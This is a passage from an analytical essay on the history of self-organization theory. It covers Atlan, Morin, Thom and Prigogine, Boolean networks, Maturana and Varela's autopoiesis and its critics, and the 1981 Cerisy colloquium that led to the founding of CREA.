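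Atlan thought the levels of an organism are related in the same way as the pair and B. Errors in building proteins harm a cell, but they also make the cells in an organ more varied, which lets them respond to more kinds of change. The organ benefits only if each cell has enough redundancy to survive its bad proteins. In a 1998 article that Marks quotes, Atlan and Irun Cohen wrote, "Redundancy for communication engineers is a burden. It is a bonus for biologists."

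An organ is an "observer" in Atlan's theory only in the sense that variety has effects at its level. Those effects may be bad, as when errors in a cell lead to a tumour. Gene duplication is a safer example than faulty proteins. When an organism carries two copies of a gene, one can keep its original function while mutations alter the other. Most of the altered copies are useless, but a few acquire a new function. Redundancy lets the organism tolerate such errors, as Atlan said, but natural selection has to preserve the useful ones.

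### Morin's disorderly humans

The sociologist Edgar Morin took the idea furthest beyond laboratory science. He and Atlan belonged to the Groupe des Dix, a circle of French thinkers who met between 1968 and 1976 to apply cybernetics and information theory to political and social questions. In 1969 the molecular biologist Jacques Monod and the virologist Jonas Salk invited Morin to spend a year at the Salk Institute in California. After he returned, Atlan introduced him to von Foerster's order from noise.

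Morin used Atlan's theory in *Le paradigme perdu* (1973) to retell how humans evolved. He wanted a process in which brain, culture and environment act on one another, whereas Monod had explained evolution by random mutations and natural selection. In Morin's account, a larger brain makes a richer culture possible, and a richer culture favours mutations that enlarge the brain. He found noise at every stage. Groups of chimpanzees and baboons live with unresolved quarrels and members who never fully fit in, and Morin thought this friction made their social life richer. He considered error part of human nature because the human brain, less tightly bound by its genes, has to choose between possible solutions and can choose wrongly.

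From experiments in which chimpanzees learned a basic language of gestures, Morin concluded that they have the brain for language but lack the right throat and a society that would develop the ability. Atlan, who discussed Morin's book at length, saw such abilities, which go unused until circumstances make them useful, as the kind of redundancy his own principle described.

The resemblance is suggestive, but Morin has no counterpart to Atlan's equation. Quarrels among baboons are not errors in a channel of measured capacity, and Morin does not explain how much quarrelling enriches a group and how much breaks it up. In *Les intuitions logiques d'Edgar Morin*, the mathematician Dacunha-Castelle (2011) similarly complains that Morin gives probability theory only a small place in his later work *La Méthode* and does not bring forward basic concepts such as noise and variability in their own right.

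### Thom against the celebration of chance

In September 1980 the mathematician René Thom attacked this way of thinking in "Halte au hasard, silence au bruit" ("Stop chance, silence noise"), an article in the French review *Le Débat*. Thom had won the Fields Medal in 1958 and founded catastrophe theory, which classifies the ways gradual changes can produce sudden jumps. Crapanzano (2018), in *Lo 'scalpo' di Laplace e la 'diserzione' della complessità*, a history of the quarrel, lists among Thom's targets Atlan, Morin, Monod, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who had just published *La Nouvelle Alliance* together. Thom charged that they all glorified chance "outrageously" and made it responsible for life, thought and the organization of the world.

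Thom considered chance an empty concept, because to call something random is only to say that we lack a description of it. He admitted that science cannot settle whether the world is deterministic, but he thought philosophers have a duty to be optimistic and assume from the start that nothing is unknowable. He believed that what looks like disorder at one scale will turn out to be order once somebody finds the right variables. He would accept order from noise only if its defenders stopped claiming that it explains anything.

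Thom's main quarrel was with Prigogine, who had received the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on dissipative structures, patterns that last only as long as energy flows through a system. At certain critical points, such a system can develop more than one pattern, and a tiny fluctuation determines which one forms. Thom objected that the fluctuation only selects among patterns that were already possible and does not create them.

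The example of the depositors with the 30 per cent threshold partly supports this. The threshold explains why a run was possible, and many different rumours could have pushed the depositors past it. But to explain why the run came this week and not next year, we also need to know about the rumour. Thom was interested in the range of possible outcomes, while his opponents also wanted to know how a particular one came about.

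Prigogine replied in the November–December issue. He was surprised to be criticized alongside Monod, whose views he had opposed, and after rereading Thom's text he still found assertions rather than proof. He argued that deterministic equations are approximations that describe the average result of many fluctuating events. He added that the search for hidden variables was more than a century old and had always failed. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had tried to derive the second law of thermodynamics this way, and Henri Poincaré had shown that the attempt did not work. Prigogine did not want to abolish determinism, and said that science needs to alternate between deterministic and random schemes.

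Morin answered in the same issue with an article on the "dialogue" of order and disorder. The charge that he had replaced order with chance does not fit him well, because he had already written in 1973 that disorder both threatens and nourishes living systems. It is still fair to ask what the dialogue explains in any particular case, and a good way to do this is to demand a mechanism, as Thom did.

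One of Prigogine's examples, which Thom discussed, shows how close the two were on the mathematics. In the baker's transformation, we stretch a square to twice its width, fold it back into a square and repeat. Each step doubles the horizontal distance between neighbouring points, so an uncertainty of one thousandth of the width spreads across the whole square in ten steps. Thom could point out that the rule is exact and involves no chance, while Prigogine could reply that no measurement is perfectly precise, so only a statistical description is useful after a few steps.

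Thom and Prigogine had changed their positions little when they returned to the subject six years later, in texts that Krzysztof Pomian collected with the earlier ones in a 1990 volume. Thom called it intellectual laziness to stop at statistics, which he thought should be the starting point for finding out what lies beneath. Prigogine and Stengers wrote that physics cannot in practice predict the throw of a die, whereas statistics gives each face a chance of one in six. That is true, but the figure comes from the symmetry of the die, and a loaded die would have other odds. Even here, the structure explains the statistics, as Thom would have expected. Crapanzano sides openly with Prigogine and treats Thom's determinism as an act of faith, which may be fair to Thom's philosophy but gives too little attention to this point.

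Atlan's theory depended less on the dispute over chance than either camp supposed. Complexity from noise requires causes that are unrelated to the message, and Thom could have accepted that without giving up determinism. Even if the bad telephone line between A and B obeys exact physical laws and an engineer could predict every crackle, the crackles are still noise, because their causes have nothing to do with what A decided.

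### Networks that nobody designed for a task

Atlan's next models involved no chance once they were running. In 1981 he, Fogelman-Soulié, Salomon and Weisbuch published a study of random Boolean networks. Each element in a Boolean network is on (1) or off (0) and switches according to logical rules. According to Wolfram Science's *Boolean networks*, Stuart Kauffman and Crayton Walker began studying random Boolean networks in the 1960s. Kauffman thought of the elements as genes, which are active or inactive.

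Atlan writes that his group's networks typically had a few hundred elements. Each element received signals from two neighbours and sent its own state to two others. Two inputs can arrive in four combinations, and a rule assigns a 1 or a 0 to each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The researchers left out the two rules that always give the same output and distributed the other 14 among the elements at random. They also chose the starting states at random. At each time step, every element computed its new state from the previous states of its two input neighbours.

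After a few dozen ticks, the network usually settled into an attractor. In some regions, each element stayed fixed at 0 or 1. In the regions between them, the elements repeated a cycle that could last a few ticks or a few dozen. No one had specified these regions in advance, and they could not be found by looking at a single element.

Such a network must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of states and a fixed rule. But 200 elements have about 10⁶⁰ joint states, so a network could in principle run for longer than the age of the universe before repeating. It settles much sooner, partly because 12 of the 14 rules can leave an element unaffected by one of its inputs. For example, an element that gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1 will stay at 0 for as long as one of them is 0. Two such elements that feed each other can lock each other at 0 and then keep their neighbours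 from changing.

The order therefore depends on the researchers' choice of two inputs per element. According to Wolfram Science, orderly behaviour is common in such networks, but with more inputs the networks soon begin to jump almost randomly from state to state. Weisbuch and Stauffer (1987), in *Phase transition in cellular random Boolean nets*, found that the change is abrupt. As they varied a parameter of their networks, the lengths of the cycles and the extent of the oscillating regions both changed character at the same critical value. Atlan's group did not design the pattern, but they chose a kind of network in which patterns are likely, much as von Foerster chose his magnets.

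In 1986 Atlan and another group of colleagues asked whether such a pattern could do anything. They let a network settle and then forced one element to follow a sequence of 0s and 1s. Most sequences disturbed the network, but some stopped an element elsewhere from oscillating. The successful sequences shared a template, such as 00\*1\*01\*1\*0 repeated, where each asterisk can be either digit, so each repetition can take any of 16 forms. The network in effect sorts sequences by whether they fit the template, which no programmer supplied.

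This is Atlan's best reply to the objection that variety is not function, because an unplanned function did appear. But it counted as a function only because the researchers looked for sequences that stop an oscillation and decided to call the stopping recognition. Atlan admits that calling the network a machine for recognizing patterns is an observer's interpretation, which projects our own experience of recognizing things onto it. The network is no better or worse off when the oscillation stops, whereas an animal that fails to recognize a predator may die. Atlan later sketched a network that would observe itself and so acquire goals, but he did not know how to build one.

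## Varela's theory of autonomous systems, from 1974

Von Foerster chose the magnets, Ashby set the homeostat's limits, and Atlan's colleagues decided what counted as recognition. Nobody makes such choices for a living cell, yet it survives only under certain conditions. In Santiago, Varela and Maturana, a collaborator of von Foerster's, tried to explain where such limits come from without invoking a designer.

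Maturana had returned to Chile in 1960 and was teaching biology to medical students, who kept asking what began when life began and had stayed the same since. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, by Maturana and Varela (1980), he recalls that he could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. According to Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself*, people usually say what life is by listing either features like these or ingredients. Both kinds of list have exceptions, since a mule cannot reproduce, for example, and a crystal can grow.

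Maturana thought that living things have a circular organization, and Varela replied that if this was enough to characterize them, it should be possible to describe it more formally. They also wanted a better name for it. A friend had written an essay about Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (*praxis*) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, Greek for "making"). From *poiesis* Maturana coined "autopoiesis", or self-production, and he and Varela wrote an essay about it in 1972.

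### A network that makes its own parts

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. By interacting, these components keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they form the boundary that makes the machine a distinct thing in space. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane and new enzymes, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep working. A car, by contrast, does not make its own parts by running. Maturana and Varela call machines that produce something other than themselves allopoietic.

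Like Ashby's homeostat, an autopoietic machine keeps something constant, but that something is its own organization, the relations of production that define it. A temperature is too high for a cell if the network stops producing itself at that temperature, so nobody has to specify the limit beforehand. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, warn against reading the theory as a version of Ashby's, because autopoiesis also involves intrinsic instability. A cell falls apart if its processes stop, while a homeostat stays intact when it is unplugged.

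The network is closed only in the sense that it sustains the same processes that sustain it. It is not isolated, since food and heat constantly cross the cell's membrane. Von Foerster had shown that an isolated system cannot organize itself, and Maturana and Varela do not dispute this.

### The 1974 model and its missing rule

Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, a paper written with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presented a computer simulation as a minimal case. Its world is a grid that holds particles of substrate (S), a catalyst (K) and links (L). Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the three reactions as formulas:

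K + 2S → K + L

L → 2S

Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁

In the first reaction, the catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link and remains unchanged. In the second, a link falls apart into substrate. In the third, a link bonds to a chain of links and lengthens it. In a run that Battle illustrates, the first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. At step 8 the chain could not close, because the program allows only wide angles between bonds. By step 16 a link had disintegrated, and this decay, which can also break membranes, helped the other links re-bond into a ring that formed a complete membrane around the catalyst.

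Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, explains how the membrane repairs itself. Substrate can pass through it, but links and catalysts cannot. The catalyst inside keeps making links, so these accumulate. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, one of the loose links is likely to drift into the gap and bond there.

When McMullin (1997) tried to reprogram the model, he found that the published algorithm did not match the published results. With Varela's permission, he printed the original FORTRAN code, which contained an interaction that no earlier description had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) call this interaction "chain-based bond inhibition" and report that the result depends on it. It prevents loose links next to the membrane from bonding. Without it, loose links inside the cell tend to bond with one another, and since bonded links cannot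 move, few are left to reach a gap in the membrane.

The 1974 result was still genuine, since the rule was in the program all along. But for 23 years the published explanation of self-repair omitted this rule, which keeps the spare parts loose. The discovery also makes the model weaker evidence that closure arises from almost nothing, because somebody had to add a rule that serves repair.

Von Kamp's more basic objection is that the model's original cells are not autopoietic. The 1974 paper's six-point test for autopoiesis requires a network to produce all its components, except permanent elements that help produce the others. No reaction in the model produces the catalyst, and von Kamp thinks the exception contradicts the circularity at the core of the definition. He extended the model until its cells could divide, and he accepts those cells as autopoietic. He also asks whether a cell with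 a hole in its membrane still qualifies. Saying no implies that the cell ceases to exist and comes back with every repair, which seems absurd, but saying yes requires a limit on how large the hole may get and how long it may last.

To test whether the boundary makes a difference, Battle used a version in which particles move freely instead of on a grid. He started with 500 substrate particles, sampled every second for 30 minutes, and counted an average of 12.46 links when links could bond and 17.56 when they could not. Nobody programmed this difference, but the boundary apparently slows the flow of substrate to the catalyst, so fewer links form.

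Battle then claims more, namely that the closed cell holds its number of links steady whatever the initial supply of substrate, and that this steadiness amounts to an internal goal. His evidence is a simpler model, without particles in space, in which the number of links L settles near 6.6. In that model he sets the rate at which substrate enters the cell at 1/(L + 1), while decaying links return substrate to the outside at a rate of 0.02L. The two rates balance when

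L(L + 1) = 50

which gives L ≈ 6.6. The amount of substrate outside does not appear in the equation, so the steadiness follows from the formula that Battle chose for the inflow. If more substrate outside made more of it flow in, as one would expect of diffusion, the number of links could change too.

### Closure without production

Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) widened the theory. Autopoiesis requires the production of components and a boundary in space, and Varela thought that neither describes an animal society well. The members of a herd do not produce one another by interacting, and a herd has no membrane. He therefore defined a more general condition, operational closure. A system is operationally closed if its processes form a network, depend on one another for their generation and realization, and together make up a unity that an observer can recognize. Autonomy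 is the way such a system works. Its opposite is control from outside, which Varela called "allonomy", according to the *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*. Every autopoietic system is operationally closed, but an operationally closed system need not produce its own material parts.

Varela applied the wider notion to the immune system and the nervous system. Maturana had already come to treat the nervous system as closed in the 1960s, when he studied colour vision with Samy Frenk and Gabriela Uribe. Many different mixtures of light give a person the same experience of colour, so they could not explain colours by mapping the light onto nerve activity. Instead they related retinal activity to the colours people report, and found that they could generate the whole range of colours this way. Maturana concluded that the outside world only triggers activity whose form the nervous system determines, and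 that nothing in the nervous system's operation distinguishes perception from hallucination.

The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that colour is not a copy of wavelengths. But someone who suspects that she is hallucinating a chair can try to sit on it, and even if her nervous system is closed, its later states will depend on whether the chair is there.

### Why the environment perturbs and does not instruct

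*The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, illustrates triggering with a ring of cells called Bittorio. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The ring sits in a random soup of 0s and 1s. When an element of the soup touches a cell, it replaces the cell's state. Some rings underwent a lasting change only after a particular pattern of touches, such as an odd number in a row, although nobody had programmed them to detect that pattern.

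A simpler ring of eight cells, all starting at 0, shows how this can happen. At each step, every cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. If a touch turns one cell to 1, its two neighbours are still at 0, so it returns to 0 at the next step. If touches turn two adjacent cells to 1 at once, each has a majority of 1s, and both stay at 1. If the rule instead turns a cell to 1 whenever it or either neighbour is 1, a single touch spreads to three cells, then five, then seven, and after four steps the whole ring is at 1.

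The same touch vanishes in one ring and takes over the other, so the touch alone does not determine the outcome. This is what Varela means when he says the environment perturbs a closed system but does not instruct it. As with Atlan's network, only an observer would say the majority ring recognizes pairs.

However, the same is true of machines that nobody would call autonomous. A coin that buys a drink from one vending machine will jam another, because each machine responds according to how somebody built it. Bittorio therefore shows that responses depend on structure, which is true of everything, but it does not show what is special about a living system. Bittorio's cells never wear out, and it continues to exist whatever state it reaches. A bacterium can also respond in many ways, but some of its responses destroy the network that produces them.

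### Two descriptions and two ways to steer

Maturana and Varela write that autopoietic machines "do not have inputs or outputs". Somebody might still be able to steer one since, they add, an observer can treat disturbances as inputs and the compensating changes as outputs. If the disturbances are regular, somebody can build the machine into a larger system as a component, and it will remain autopoietic.

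A brewer who uses an input–output description treats yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol. He records how sugar and temperature affect the yield, and adjusts an input if the yield is too low. In a description by closure, the alcohol is a by-product of the cells' own upkeep. The brewer then has to ask which changes the cells can compensate for without dying, and to expect that the same change may have a different effect next time, because the last one altered the cells.

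Both descriptions are true of the same vat. The first is simpler and works as long as the brewer stays within the conditions he has records for. The second explains why the records eventually fail, since above a certain temperature more heat kills the yeast instead of producing more alcohol. A person who wants to steer a closed system can choose the disturbance but not the response, though if she knows the system well, she can often find a disturbance that produces the response she wants. Viruses do something similar without any knowledge, causing infected cells to make more viruses until many of the cells burst.

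Autonomy in Varela's sense therefore gives little protection against manipulation. Von Kamp likewise concludes that autopoiesis is a step towards a high degree of autonomy but not sufficient for it. A cell's resistance to interference depends on how much it can compensate for, which the definition does not specify.

### Is closure a fact or a choice of description?

Maturana liked to say that everything said is said by an observer. Yet he and Varela also held that an autopoietic machine's identity does not depend on its interactions with an observer, whereas the observer decides where an allopoietic machine begins and ends. These claims are compatible if, as with Ashby's pendulums, the observer chooses what to look at and the system determines the result, which here is whether the chosen processes form a closed network.

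Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, describes a way to check for closure. He builds on Beer's work with the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Beer and Gaul treat each update of a cell as a chemical reaction, with the states of the cell and its neighbours as the ingredients and the cell's new state as the product. They draw an arrow from one reaction to another whenever the product of the first is an ingredient of the second. The resulting graph is the glider's organization, and from it they can work out which surroundings the glider survives and which destroy it. Gaul extends the method to a larger family of grids and then to a continuous space.

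Closure is a matter of fact once somebody has fixed the reactions and the arrows, but the first step still leaves room for choice. Battle says that patterns in the Game of Life lack a clear boundary and so do not look lifelike in Maturana and Varela's sense, though he notes that Beer disagrees. Gaul counts some of the switched-off cells around a glider as part of it, and these cells serve as its boundary. Battle and Gaul differ only about which cells belong to the glider, not about how the grid behaves.

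The choice matters more when "depends on" is defined loosely. The heating in a house depends on the temperature and the temperature depends on the heating, so every thermostat would count as part of a closed system. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, count eight related notions of closure that researchers proposed between 1952 and 2015, and complain that people confuse organizational closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles. They define it as a circle of efficient causes. An efficient cause, in Aristotle's terms, is what brings something about, as an enzyme brings about a reaction. A closed system therefore has to produce its own efficient causes. The thermostat fails this test because it did not make the boiler, and the 1974 model appears to fail it too, since nothing in it makes the catalyst.

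This stricter definition is an improvement because it excludes ordinary feedback and still includes cells. Rubin and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully describe such closure. They offer this as an interpretation and use it to question whether AI systems have closure, though they accept that a computer can simulate aspects of a living system. Gaul's gliders count somewhat against their view, because a glider's organization, its possible responses and the conditions under which it dies all follow from an explicit rule. A defender of the view could reply that the glider produces only its pattern, while the computer that runs the grid provides everything else. The dispute then depends on whether the pattern or the physical machinery counts as the system.

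### Is closure enough for life, or for a point of view?

Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. They treat reproduction and evolution as secondary, since a thing has to exist before it can reproduce. The restriction to physical space excludes gliders, but the definition may still include some strange candidates, such as the laboratory micelles Von Kamp mentions. These are tiny clusters of soap-like molecules that make more of themselves, and some researchers have called them alive although they contain no genes. Anyone who accepts the definition must call them alive if they produce and maintain themselves. Others will conclude that life requires more than autopoiesis.

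One proposed addition is semantic closure, in which symbols help to build what interprets them. For example, a cell's DNA specifies the proteins that the cell uses to read its DNA. In *Closing the Loop* (2024, revised 2025), López-Díaz and Gershenson try to show how this could have evolved step by step from simple reaction networks. They aim to cover autopoiesis, anticipation and adaptation in a single model. Von Kamp notes that semantic closure is supposed to be a requirement for open-ended evolution and autonomy, not for life itself. On that view, the micelles might be alive but could not evolve very far.

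Varela's followers disagree about whether closure gives a system a point of view. In the 1972 essay, he and Maturana reject purpose altogether and say that it belongs to the observer's description. *Living systems* defends this position, in which living things, like everything else in nature, have no goals and nothing is good or bad for them. Varela (1997) moved away from this position in *Patterns of Life* and tied an organism's identity to its cognition. *Life and mind* (Thompson, 2004), a tribute to Varela, traces the links between autopoiesis and his later study of lived experience, and brings teleology, or explanation by purposes, back into the discussion. The enactive approach grew out of this later work. An enactivist would say that sugar becomes food only because there are bacteria whose networks depend on it.

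Enactivists are right that sugar's chemistry makes it nourishing only in relation to the organisms that use it. But the definition of autopoiesis only distinguishes a network that continues from one that stops. A starving bacterium is just as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies, so the definition cannot explain why starving would be worse. Enactivists therefore add adaptivity, the ability to detect an approaching limit and move away from it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it runs out of energy has this ability, but the cell in the 1974 model does not. Even adaptivity shows only that some conditions are better for the bacterium's survival, not that the bacterium experiences them as better.

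### Why Varela did not want to apply the theory to societies

The essay on autopoiesis was supposed to have a second appendix, on its social and ethical implications. It never appeared, because Maturana and Varela could not agree on what it should say. Maturana published his own views in the introduction to the 1980 book.

He defines a social system as a group of autopoietic systems that, as they maintain themselves, form the medium in which they do so. Such a system tends to preserve itself because it favours conduct that confirms it. He infers that societies left to themselves drift towards totalitarianism, and that avoiding this takes an ethical choice. People can resist because they can step back and observe their society, so "An observer always is potentially antisocial." His ideal is an anarchist society without fixed hierarchies. Love is central to his account because loving somebody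 means seeing how society treats that person.

Some of this is perceptive, but it does not follow from the biology. The step from self-preservation to totalitarianism assumes that a society stays stable by restricting people's conduct, but a society might instead last because it lets its members quarrel and leave. Maturana also settles a moral question by the way he defines a social system. In his terms, a person whom others use in a way that does not involve her own autopoiesis is not a member of the system. That gives a reason to condemn a forced labour camp, but it doesn't help explain how one works.

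Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist, applied the idea to society. In his theory a society consists of communications, which give rise to further communications, while people belong to its surroundings. This describes part of how institutions work. A court can deal with a grievance only after somebody has put it in legal terms, and its ruling then becomes material for later rulings. It is harder to show that communications produce one another. A question leads to an answer only if somebody hears it and replies, so the people whom Luhmann places outside the system seem to do the producing. He could answer that a cell also needs food from outside, but food does not assemble the cell's enzymes the way people compose replies.

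Varela's reluctance comes partly from his definitions, since he had already seen with the herd that social life fits badly with the production of components inside a boundary. Operational closure avoids this problem, but a political one remains. Maturana and Varela write that when cells form a larger autopoietic organism, their own upkeep becomes subordinate to that of the whole. This is unobjectionable for a liver cell, which the body can replace. If a nation were such an organism, the same reasoning would make its citizens replaceable, and a government could present their sacrifice as a biological necessity.

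The 1972 essay contains an argument against this step. Living systems that depend closely on one another form a larger unit, and an observer may for that reason call the unit autopoietic. Maturana and Varela say the observer may be mistaken, because the unit may last only because its members produce themselves. A nation could be a unit of this kind, and it would then have no life of its own to put above its members' lives.

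Dupuy (2017), in *Social Self–Organization and Self–Deconstruction*, remembers Varela as always reluctant to apply his ideas to society, and describes Maturana and Luhmann as "rasher". Varela was more indulgent towards Dupuy and collaborated with him, because Dupuy looked for closure in existing philosophy and social science about society rather than starting from the biology of cells.

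## The 1981 Cerisy colloquium and the founding of CREA

Dupuy came to self-organization from social criticism. He had trained at the École polytechnique, an elite French engineering school. In the 1970s he joined the social critic Ivan Illich, who ran the CIDOC centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in attacking the large institutions of industrial society. They argued that such institutions destroy people's ability to manage for themselves and can defeat their own purpose.

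In an invented example, a commuter drives 40 kilometres a day in one hour, but also works three hours a day to pay for the car. Over those four hours she averages 10 kilometres an hour, which is slower than a bicycle. She can't simply go back to cycling, because jobs and shops move further away once most people have cars. The example shows why Dupuy needed more than a critique. Nobody is to blame, since everybody bought a car to save time and nobody wanted the result.

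In 1976, during one of Dupuy's stays in Cuernavaca, Illich put him in touch with von Foerster. Lavallée reports that von Foerster urged Dupuy to contact Atlan and Varela. Varela never worked at von Foerster's laboratory but, according to Gaian Systems, often visited it.

Dupuy met Atlan through the Groupe des Dix, to which Atlan and Morin belonged. In their history of the group, *De la légende dorée aux querelles d'héritage*, Vivien and Dicks (2019) recount that the economist Jacques Attali invited Dupuy to speak there in May 1976. Dupuy presented a conjecture of von Foerster's about when a collective escapes its members' control. He did so clumsily, by his own account, and Atlan was the only person in a sceptical audience who saw its point.

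The group was close to its end by then. It had set out to give politics scientific foundations, but its members disagreed about how far they could use metaphors to bring scientific ideas into politics, and some feared rule by experts. They had planned a manifesto and a glossary but completed neither.

### From physics to politics

Five years later a larger team took up the same problem at Cerisy-la-Salle, a château in Normandy that hosts week-long intellectual meetings. Triclot (2013), in *Les colloques scientifiques à Cerisy*, counts eight scientific colloquia there between 1970 and 1984. Some dealt with management and operations research (the mathematics of planning tasks such as production and deliveries), and the rest with self-organization. Triclot sees a continuity between the two groups, because the French had understood cybernetics mainly as a science of efficient organization.

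The colloquium "L'auto-organisation. De la physique au politique" ("Self-organization: from physics to politics") ran from 10 to 17 June 1981. A team at the CNRS, the French national research organization, had spent two years preparing it. Dupuy worked with the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Pierre Livet, with Fogelman-Soulié and Weisbuch, who had studied random Boolean networks with Atlan, and with economists, sociologists and ecologists. Atlan and Varela advised them. The proceedings, *L'Auto-organisation* (1983), include *La contingence dans les affaires humaines*, a debate between the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and René Girard on whether human affairs could have turned out otherwise. Three months after Cerisy, a second conference, "Disorder and Order", met at Stanford University, where von Foerster called order and disorder our inventions.

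The team wanted to know whether the concepts of self-organization could properly be transferred between the natural sciences and the study of society. The answer depends partly on whether a formal rule or only a word is being transferred. A depositor with a 30 per cent threshold follows the same kind of rule as an element in a Boolean network. Any mathematical result about the rule therefore also holds for depositors if they follow it, which can be checked. There is no comparable check for the word "autonomy", which has several meanings.

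The philosopher Isabelle Stengers later ran a seminar on concepts that spread through many sciences, such as order, norm and complexity. In Lavallée's summary, the fate of such a concept depends on the controversy it starts. If scientists accept the concept, its spread looks natural in retrospect, and if they reject it, people call the spread propaganda. This is a shrewd description of how scientists talk about borrowed ideas, but it doesn't help an economist decide today whether to borrow one. Scientists may also accept a concept for bad reasons, such as the money it attracts.

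### The break-up of the "auto" vocabulary

Many of the words used at Cerisy began with "auto", the French prefix for "self": autonomy, self-organization, self-regulation, self-reference and, most important in politics, *autogestion*, or self-management. *Autogestion* first described how workers ran firms in Yugoslavia. After the protests of May 1968, the "second left", French socialists who distrusted both Marxist orthodoxy and state ownership, extended the word to many kinds of democratic experiments.

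Pierre Rosanvallon, one of their theorists, had helped connect self-management with biology. He commissioned a 1973 book from the biologist Henri Laborit, who proposed that every worker should spend two hours a day learning about problems at every level from the firm to the planet. In 1976 Rosanvallon wrote that self-management, as a new idea, should draw on new research, including biology. But his paper in the Cerisy volume was called "Formation and disintegration of the 'auto' galaxy". In 2018 he described *autogestion* as a word that had marked a period and given people an identity.

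The galaxy was always likely to break up, because its members needed different kinds of evidence. Experiments can show that cells maintain themselves, but only experience in factories can show whether workers run a factory well. The idea of order without a planner appealed to people on the left who wanted workers' councils, but also to people who wanted free markets, and the theory of cells gave no way to decide which of them was right. Vivien and Dicks report that Alain Laurent, who joined the Groupe des Dix at its start, considered himself an "anarcho-liberal" and later founded a French society devoted to Ayn Rand, the American novelist who defended capitalism and selfishness.

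A critical history of the château's meetings, *Théorie et politique à Cerisy (1968-1986)*, describes a shift in these years from a desire for politics to a "new cybernetic discourse". This account fits the general trend but describes Castoriadis's contribution poorly.

### Castoriadis on closure and freedom

Castoriadis, born in 1922, was also a psychoanalyst and had co-founded the revolutionary group Socialisme ou Barbarie. He accepted much of Varela's biology. In *Logica del magma* (Castoriadis, 1992), the Italian version of his Cerisy paper, he agreed that a living thing makes a world of its own, in which nothing can appear until the organism has transformed it. But he objected to the name "biological autonomy". He argued that people are autonomous when they make their own law explicitly and, as far as they can, knowingly, so that they can also change it knowingly.

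Castoriadis said that if autonomy meant closure, a paranoiac who fits every event into a rigid system would be a model of autonomy, and so would the society in George Orwell's *1984*. He preferred the term "self-constitution" for what cells do, and described autonomy as an opening.

Varela can partly reply that operational closure doesn't mean rigidity. By his definition, the nervous system of a person who listens to objections is just as closed as the paranoiac's, so the paranoiac is not an especially good example of closure. But with this reply Varela concedes the point that matters most to Castoriadis, which is that if both people are closed, we can't use closure to tell which of them is free. The same is true of societies.

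Castoriadis thought that every society has made its own laws, and so has been autonomous in Varela's sense. Most have hidden this from themselves by crediting their laws to gods, ancestors or nature, and he called these societies heteronomous. He held that people had broken with this only twice, in ancient Greece and in Western Europe, when they began to ask whether their gods were false and their laws unjust. A single traditional society that argued openly about its laws would refute the claim that this happened only twice, but the distinction between societies that recognize their laws as their own and those that don't would still hold.

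Knowing how a collective process works may not be enough to change it, though. Every depositor in a bank run could have read Diamond and Dybvig and still have good reason to withdraw her money before the others do. Castoriadis could answer that people who understand bank runs can pass a law that insures deposits. But to do that they need an institution through which to act together, which understanding alone does not provide.

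Castoriadis came to this view through politics. In Greece in December 1944, he watched crowds follow the Communist party as it tried to take power, and concluded that this was not a revolution because the crowds had formed no organizations of their own. Russian workers had formed such organizations in 1917, but the Bolshevik party had taken away their power by 1921. Castoriadis therefore supported self-management, but asked what people would be managing. Prisoners might manage their prison, and workers their assembly line, without changing what a prison or an assembly line is. He wanted self-organization to extend beyond matters like the canteen menu, so that people could question everything, including their technology and their schools.

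This makes a democracy unlike a cell, whose organization sets the limits within which it survives. A democracy has to set its own limits and can get them wrong. Castoriadis pointed out that no constitution can prevent 67 per cent of the people from one day voting away the rights of the other 33 per cent. He thought the only protection was an education that teaches citizens to limit themselves.

Castoriadis also doubted that formal models could capture a society. He called something a "magma" if we can extract any number of well-defined sets from it but can't rebuild it by putting those sets together. His example was everything a person can remember, imagine or dream. The person may try to separate the thoughts about her family from the rest, but some chain of associations leads from each of the others back to her family. Dupuy replied that the definition also fits what mathematicians call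 a class, such as the collection of all sets, which is precisely defined but isn't itself a set. Castoriadis granted that the objection was formally correct but kept the idea.

Even if societies are magmas, a model may explain part of what happens in them. A model of a bank run needs the depositors' thresholds for withdrawing their money, but it can leave out what money means to them. Modelling seems weaker at explaining actions that depend on meaning, such as obeying a law because one thinks it is sacred.

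### CREA's first programme

In January 1982, Dupuy, Dumouchel and the writer Jean-Marie Domenach founded the Centre de recherche en épistémologie et autonomie (CREA) at the École polytechnique. The school had about twenty laboratories in the natural sciences and mathematics, and CREA became its third centre in the human sciences. In the interview *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer*, Dupuy (2013) recalls that the school would accept a centre for philosophy only if it kept something of the mathematical spirit.

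One of CREA's first public seminars looked for formal models in the great works of political philosophy and economics, from Hobbes and Rousseau to Marx and Keynes. Dupuy jokes that the participants "put them into equations". The aim was to compare the works, since two models can turn out to have the same structure. French philosophers, Dupuy says, prefer to treat each thinker's work as a closed system that can't be measured against another. Hobbes gives supreme power to one man or an assembly, while Rousseau gives it to the whole people, but on Dupuy's reading both wanted a society that owes its unity only to itself, and both ended up placing supreme power outside society.

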